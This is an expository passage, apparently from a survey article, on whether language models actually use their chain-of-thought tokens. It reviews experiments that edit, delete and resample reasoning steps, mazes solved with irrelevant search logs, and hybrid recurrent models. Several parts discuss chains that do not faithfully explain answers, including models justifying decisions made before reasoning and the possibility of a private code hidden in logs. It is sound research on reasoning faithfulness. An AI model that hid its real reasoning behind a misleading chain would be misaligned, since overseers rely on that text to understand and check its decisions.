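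An unchanged answer has at least four possible causes. The model may never have used the token. It may have a second copy of the information, either elsewhere in the text or in the cached activations at the position that produced the token, as the automaton network of Zhang, Du and colleagues did after training on errors. It may recompute the value from the question. Or it may use the token, detect that something is wrong, and correct it. Researchers can separate some of these cases by changing every written copy at once, choosing a problem too long to redo in one pass, or checking whether the model writes the original value again later.

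A changed answer can mislead too, since an edit that makes no sense may simply confuse the model. A stronger test replaces a value with another valid one and compares the outcome with that of a hypothesised program. Let x be the question, z_1 to z_k the values written so far, and F the program's rule for getting from these to the answer. The researcher replaces z_k with v and checks whether the model's answer equals

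F(x, z_1, ..., z_(k−1), v)

This is most informative when the result differs from the original answer. If the answer has eight digits, a model that is merely disrupted will almost never produce this particular wrong number.

Early experiments used less specific edits. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains short or inserted mistakes in them. The answer often stayed the same, though how often depended on the task, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). This showed that readers can't assume an answer follows from the text above it, but it didn't rule out any of the four explanations.

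### Tokens as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran the stronger test in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, using Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it to do long multiplication and to find the largest path sum in a grid of two-digit numbers. The multiplication chains handle one digit at a time, with lines such as "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2", and then add up the partial products. The grid chains list the largest sum for each cell.

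The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with these chains, but without them it struggled from three-digit by three-digit multiplication onwards and failed completely on larger numbers. So it could not have been redoing the whole problem in one pass, although it might still have been redoing a single step.

Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments to test what the chain has to contain. In the first, they removed everything except numbers and symbols from the multiplication chains, which turned the line above into "3*8 4 2", and trained the model on the result. Its accuracy was about as good as before, and sometimes better. In the second, they replaced the written numbers with vectors that have ten slots for each digit, one for each possible value. The digit 4 and carry 2 become a vector of 20 numbers, with a 1 in two places and zeros elsewhere. Accuracy on multiplication was almost identical.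 On 4-by-5 grids, where the vectors have to hold larger numbers, it fell by 9%.

A model can therefore do the same work in a notation that nobody would read as an explanation. But the researchers chose both notations and trained the model on them with the correct values as labels, so the experiments don't show that a model would invent such a notation.

For the interventions, they took problems with two four-digit numbers or a 4-by-4 grid and replaced one number in each chain that the model had written. The new number had the same number of digits, and if it had more than one, the same first digit. They deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one case the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The first step gives 21, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 2, and the researchers changed the carry to 4:

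| Step | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry **4** |
| 9 × 7 + carry | 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 67: digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 + carry | 34: digit 4, carry 3 | 34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 + carry | 59 | 59 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471, as a simulated program would. Zhu and colleagues count an intervention as successful when the model's output matches the simulation. Many interventions succeeded on both tasks, though clearly fewer on multiplication than on grids. Part of that difference may come from the scoring. Many grid cells are not on the best path, and if editing one of them leaves the simulated answer unchanged, a model unaffected by the edit would also match it.

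Most of the failures had other causes. The largest group came from shortcuts, usually in multiplications by 0 or 1. In one chain, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model then wrote the original partial product, which contradicted that digit. It had apparently copied 7967 instead of collecting the digits it had written. Other failures came from adding the partial products wrongly or copying them wrongly into the sum.

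The shortcut shows that the hypothesised program was wrong for some inputs, because the real procedure includes something like "if the multiplier is 1, copy the number". It doesn't refute the view that tokens act as variables. The same chain can therefore contain an unfaithful line of working next to one the model relies on, and only an edit can distinguish them.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much computation a model can do between two tokens. In 5-by-5 grids, they merged neighbouring values so that each new vector could depend on up to three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. They trained probes to read the next value from the model's activations. Merging made little difference for values with one or two digits, but for larger values accuracy dropped almost to zero. With or without merging, the value became readable only from around layer 20. The results fit the idea that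 a forward pass can perform only a limited number of dependent operations and that larger numbers require more of them.

These results come from one small model that had learned a fixed algorithm from tens of thousands of worked examples, so it's not surprising that the tokens behave like variables. In ordinary reasoning, nobody knows the algorithm in advance, and it's often unclear which words hold a value.

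### Deletion and logical depth

Deleting tokens requires no hypothesis about a program, so it works on any text. Its results are easy to misread, however, because a long chain may contain very little computation. Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth, from the 1980s, makes the difference precise. Roughly, the depth of a string x is

depth_s(x) = the shortest running time of any program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program

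A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, since the shortest program contains them. The final position in a long simulation can be deep. Its shortest description may be the starting position and the rules, and a program built from these has to run through all the steps. Allowing only s extra bits excludes programs that store the final position.

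*Effective logical depth*, a measure that Wang and colleagues presented in 2026, applies this idea to chains of thought by deleting parts of them. The reasoning behind such a measure is that a model can do two very different things with a damaged chain. It can read off an answer that is still there, or it can solve what remains of the problem. Suppose a model has written the running parities of a 100-bit string and must now answer immediately:

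| Deleted | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| The first 50 parities | Read the last one |
| Every second parity, but not the last | Read the last one |
| The last 50 parities | Start from the 50th and work out 50 more bits |
| All of them | Work out all 100 bits |

The first three deletions remove the same number of tokens, but only one of them leaves the model with much to compute. The first 50 parities were just as necessary when the model wrote the chain, but by the end, the last token contains all the relevant information from them.

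Reasoning models also tend to state their answer several times. If a chain mentions the answer in five sentences and a researcher deletes each sentence with a probability of one half, at least one mention survives in 97% of cases. *First Try Matters* found that most later candidate answers only repeat the previous one. This repetition may explain a result reported in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), in which a model's performance barely suffered when researchers cut out half of its reasoning. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, takes the result as a reason for caution, because the chain may not be linked to the final output. But a model that relied entirely on its chain to reach the answer, and then repeated the answer there, would also perform well after the deletion.

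To measure how much a step contributes, researchers have to remove it before the model writes later text that uses its result, and they also have to remove any statement of the answer. They then have to decide whether the model may write more after the deletion. If it may, it can rewrite the missing steps and reach the same answer with only some extra tokens. Deletion also changes the number and positions of the remaining tokens, which can cause errors in a network that tracks its place by counting them, like Merrill and Sabharwal's automaton.

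### How much each part raises the chance of success

Instead of damaging a finished chain, researchers can stop at some point and sample many new endings. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model gets from there to the correct answer y*:

pot(c_(<t); x) = P(y = y* | question x, first part of the chain c_(<t))

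They estimate the potential from 128 continuations, which gives a typical error of about four percentage points when the true value is 50%. If the potential jumps from 20% to 70% during one sentence, the model solved something in that sentence that it usually fails at. A flat stretch means only that the model could reliably have written that stretch again. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, a long multiplication may be essential even if it leaves the potential unchanged.

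They prove that, averaged over chains that end correctly, the potential can't fall as a chain gets longer. They read this as a sign that a chain accumulates evidence, but the theorem holds for any random process. Suppose the potential is 50%, and the next sentence raises it to 80% or lowers it to 20%, with equal probability. Averaged over all chains, it stays at 50%. But 80% of the chains that end correctly contain the sentence that raised the potential, so their average is 0.8·80% + 0.2·20% = 68%. The rise comes from selecting the successful chains. The potential can still show where an individual chain became more or less likely to end correctly.

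On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the curves were far from smooth. These are the shares of correct chains with each feature, leaving out problems that a model always solves:

| Model | Steady progress | Sharp drop | Sharp rise | Rise only at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
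| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Some of the sharp rises in potential come from mathematical insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical in x and y. Others are hard to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B got through the difficult part of one problem with little gain in potential, and most of the rise came when it worked out one remaining quantity and added two numbers. The drops usually come from approaches that look promising but lead nowhere. Rises at the end are mostly lucky guesses. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B followed a useless approach for a long time, then gave the correct answer, which it labeled a guess. The text before the answer contributed almost nothing, but a benchmark that checks only answers would count the chain as a success.

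This pattern fits Kim, Wu and colleagues' account, in which a few hard steps separate long stretches of easy ones. We can't tell from it how the model uses the tokens, because a stored value and a good hint would both raise the potential.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of individual sentences in a chain of thought. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

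Their simplest measure is to stop the model before and after a sentence, make it answer 100 times at each point, and compare the two sets of answers. By this measure, calculations were the most important sentences. But the method undervalues a sentence whose effect comes later. For example, one problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with five digits of four bits each, which makes 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 needs only three bits. A sentence like "let me check the first digit" would hardly change an immediate answer, but it could determine the final answer if the model is free to continue.

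The second measure therefore lets the model finish. It compares 100 continuations that keep the sentence S with 100 that replace it by a newly sampled sentence T, and it keeps only the replacements that differ from S in meaning:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T, where T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If the model always answers either 19 or 20, and answers 19 in 90% of runs with a sentence and 50% without it, the sentence's importance is about 0.51. By this measure, planning sentences and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations and recalled facts.

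The two rankings don't conflict. The calculation is necessary, but once the model has a plan that includes it, the model will carry out much the same calculation in nearly every continuation, so no single version makes a difference. This is the "recomputed" kind of null result.

To measure the links between sentences more directly, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results correlated positively with the resampling measure in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, typically plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. So the model does refer back to such sentences, but the weak correlations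 leave many of the links between sentences unexplained.

### Models trained on irrelevant traces

The most serious challenge to the stored-state account comes from models that learned to write the wrong chain altogether. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a route through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The chain is a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

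f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell four steps from the start, three columns and two rows from the goal, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. The log records every cell that the algorithm adds to the list or explores, with its coordinates and both numbers, so a program can check each line.

Some networks trained on the correct log for each maze. Others trained on the same mazes and the same correct routes, but with the log of a different, randomly chosen maze in between. Each network saw 500,000 examples. The mazes were either labyrinths without loops or more open, cave-like layouts, and "new caves" in this table come from a generator that neither group had trained on:

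| Training mazes | Chain in training | Routes correct, same kind of maze | Routes correct, new caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinths | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Labyrinths | Correct log | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Labyrinths | Another maze's log | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Caves | Correct log | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Caves | Another maze's log | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on incorrect traces never produced a valid trace, yet they performed as well as those trained on correct traces, or much better. Training on a mix of the two worked worse than training on either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues think this suggests that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

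Reinforcement learning on correct routes made the networks more accurate but did not make their logs more valid. The cave network trained on correct logs improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on cave mazes, while the share of its correct routes that had a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The labyrinth network trained on wrong logs improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on labyrinths and still never wrote a valid log.

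In these mazes, a chain can help a lot without describing a search of the maze the model has to solve. If the chain doesn't describe the right maze, it doesn't seem able to hold the state of a search through it, at least not in any ordinary sense.

### Three replies

The network might still use the irrelevant log as a private code, for instance by picking one whose coordinates encode something about the real maze. Supervised training discourages this, because the researchers paired mazes and logs at random, so the network had the lowest loss if its logs revealed nothing about the maze. Such a code is harder to rule out after reinforcement learning, which would have rewarded any code that led to more correct routes. A direct test would be to swap the finished logs between mazes just before the network writes its route. If the routes stay correct, the logs held nothing specific to the maze.

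There is also evidence that other models can often use a model's useful reasoning. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain. As little as 20% of the chain could let the weaker model solve problems it had never solved before, even when the two models came from different families, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-0.6B. A code known only to the model that wrote it could not have helped, though the chain could still contain such a code alongside its ordinary meaning.

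The second reply is that the logs provide extra computation. They are thousands of tokens long, and a network can use those positions to work on the real maze while it writes about another one, much as it can with filler tokens. If so, irrelevant chains should help when the work can be done in parallel and fail when it must be done serially. Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, ran a follow-up that allows this comparison. They used artificial word problems in which one quantity depends on others, with all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. Each chain defines one quantity per sentence, as in "w = 18" and then "A = 3 + w = 21". Their networks had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 operations.

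The follow-up included networks that gave only an answer, and others whose training chains had the opening sentences scrambled into a jumble of the same tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Chain in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
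| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Everything scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Another problem's chain | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Networks with another problem's chain averaged 81.7% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for networks without any chain. These averages are high because most of the problems are short. At ten operations, accuracy was 36.6% with the irrelevant chain and 58.2% with no chain. Beyond the training range, both were close to the roughly 15% a network would get by always answering 0. So here the extra positions didn't help, and writing about another problem did some harm.

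Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in depth. A new type of maze changes the layout of a fixed-size grid, whereas a harder word problem adds operations that must be done in sequence. This agrees with the theory, in which extra positions make a computation wider but not deeper.

The scrambled chains also fit. When 10% of the chain is scrambled, the network loses the first sentence or two, which it can probably work out in a single pass when it reaches the first readable sentence. At 30%, it has to work out more in that pass, and accuracy drops on long problems but stays far above that of a network with no chain. The checking program rejected every chain from these networks because the scrambled start made it invalid. But the readable part could still hold a state, so the absence of valid chains is a much weaker finding here than for the swapped chains.

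The last reply is that the benefit comes from training. Even a log from another maze follows the rules of mazes, in that neighbouring cells have neighbouring coordinates and costs go up by one with each step. A network trained to predict such logs has thousands of extra tokens from which to learn how grids work, while a network trained only on routes has very few. The network trained on logs might then find better routes even without writing a log, and testing it without one would show whether it does.

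An experiment with Qwen3-8B supports this reply, since that model had learned a great deal before it ever saw the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 labyrinths:

| Chain in fine-tuning | Same kind of maze | Labyrinths with long corridors | New caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct log | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Another maze's log | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

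They regard these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model fine-tuned with irrelevant logs did far better than the model without fine-tuning, which solved 1.3% of the labyrinths. But the irrelevant logs gave no gain over fine-tuning on routes alone, which is the comparison that matters. Correct logs gave a large gain over routes alone on the labyrinths with long corridors, but not on the caves.

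Extra computation and training effects may both have contributed in the small maze networks, and the published comparisons don't separate them. The experiments do show that a chain can help without being a correct account of the problem, but they don't show that content is irrelevant when one pass is not enough. On word problems with 15 operations, a correct chain raised accuracy from 24.7% to 98.8%, and the only other chain with similar accuracy was correct apart from its opening.

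### Networks with a state of their own

A transformer may benefit from written tokens because it has no other way to return a late result to its early layers. If so, a network with a built-in running state might need them less. Hybrid models make it possible to test this because they replace some attention layers with recurrent ones, which pass a fixed-size state from each position to the next. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMo3-7B, a transformer, with OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has a closely matched training recipe. Each model comes in a version that answers directly and a version that reasons first.

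The five tasks combine recall, which means finding something in the text, with state tracking. In one, a chain of collisions changes the velocities of a set of particles and the model has to give a final velocity. In another, it works out a variable that depends on layers of other variables. The researchers increased the number of items and the number of steps together:

| Task and size | Transformer with reasoning | Hybrid with reasoning |
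|---|---|---|
| 32 particles, 32 collisions | 49% | 94% |
| 32 variables, 32 layers | 56% | 30% |

Without reasoning, both models scored 27 to 40% on the collisions, which is near chance, and fell to chance on the larger sets of variables. With reasoning, both were perfect or nearly perfect on small problems. The hybrid's built-in state therefore did not replace written tokens, though it seems to have helped the hybrid sustain a long series of updates. The transformer was better at looking up scattered values.

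Rawat and colleagues see this as consistent with the State over Tokens view but acknowledge that the test is indirect. They edited no tokens and tested only one pair of models, and the reasoning versions also had different training. Much of the failure on large problems came from chains that ran out of space before reaching an answer, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself, so the scores reflect more than the ability to keep a state. The result does make it unlikely that any recurrent memory would do the same job as the text, as one simple version of the stored-state account holds.

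### Used but incomplete

If editing a reasoning token changes the answer, this proves that the model uses the token, but not that the chain explains the answer. The answer can also depend on the question in ways that the chain leaves out. A complete explanation would have to include those influences and show why the model wrote that chain rather than another.

The first condition suggests the opposite experiment, changing the question and leaving the chain alone. Suppose a model has written the running parities of 1011 up to the third bit, and the researcher then flips the first bit in the question. A model that relies on its stored parity will give the same answer as before. If the answer changes, the model has gone back to the question, even if the chain appears to show it using the stored parity.

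The second condition often fails even when the chain affects the answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that a written plan can determine everything that follows. But the text may not show why the model chose that plan. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues were able to reverse some models' decisions before the first reasoning token, and the models then often justified the new decision in their chains.

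A useful chain can even be wrong. Puduppully and colleagues checked the networks that had trained only on correct chains. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid chain, and at 23 operations 31.6% did. About half of these invalid chains had broken syntax or used symbols in the wrong order. In nearly all the others, a step used the wrong quantity, and the answer survived for one of four reasons:

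| What happened to the mistake, at 23 operations | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The value was right anyway | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected the answer, which happened to match | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

In the largest group, the network wrote the name of one quantity where it needed another with the same value, say 21. The stored number was correct, so the computation was sound, but the chain gave a false explanation of why it used 21. None of these chains contained an arithmetic error, so checking only the sums would not have revealed the mistake.

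Chains can also contain steps that belong to a different question. The researchers had trained the network only on problems whose answer was the quantity at the end of the longest line of dependencies. When they asked for another quantity in the same text, the network sometimes calculated unnecessary ones too, and 89 to 97% of these led to the end of the longest line. The network had probably learned to calculate towards that end point, though a reader might mistake the extra steps for careful preparation.
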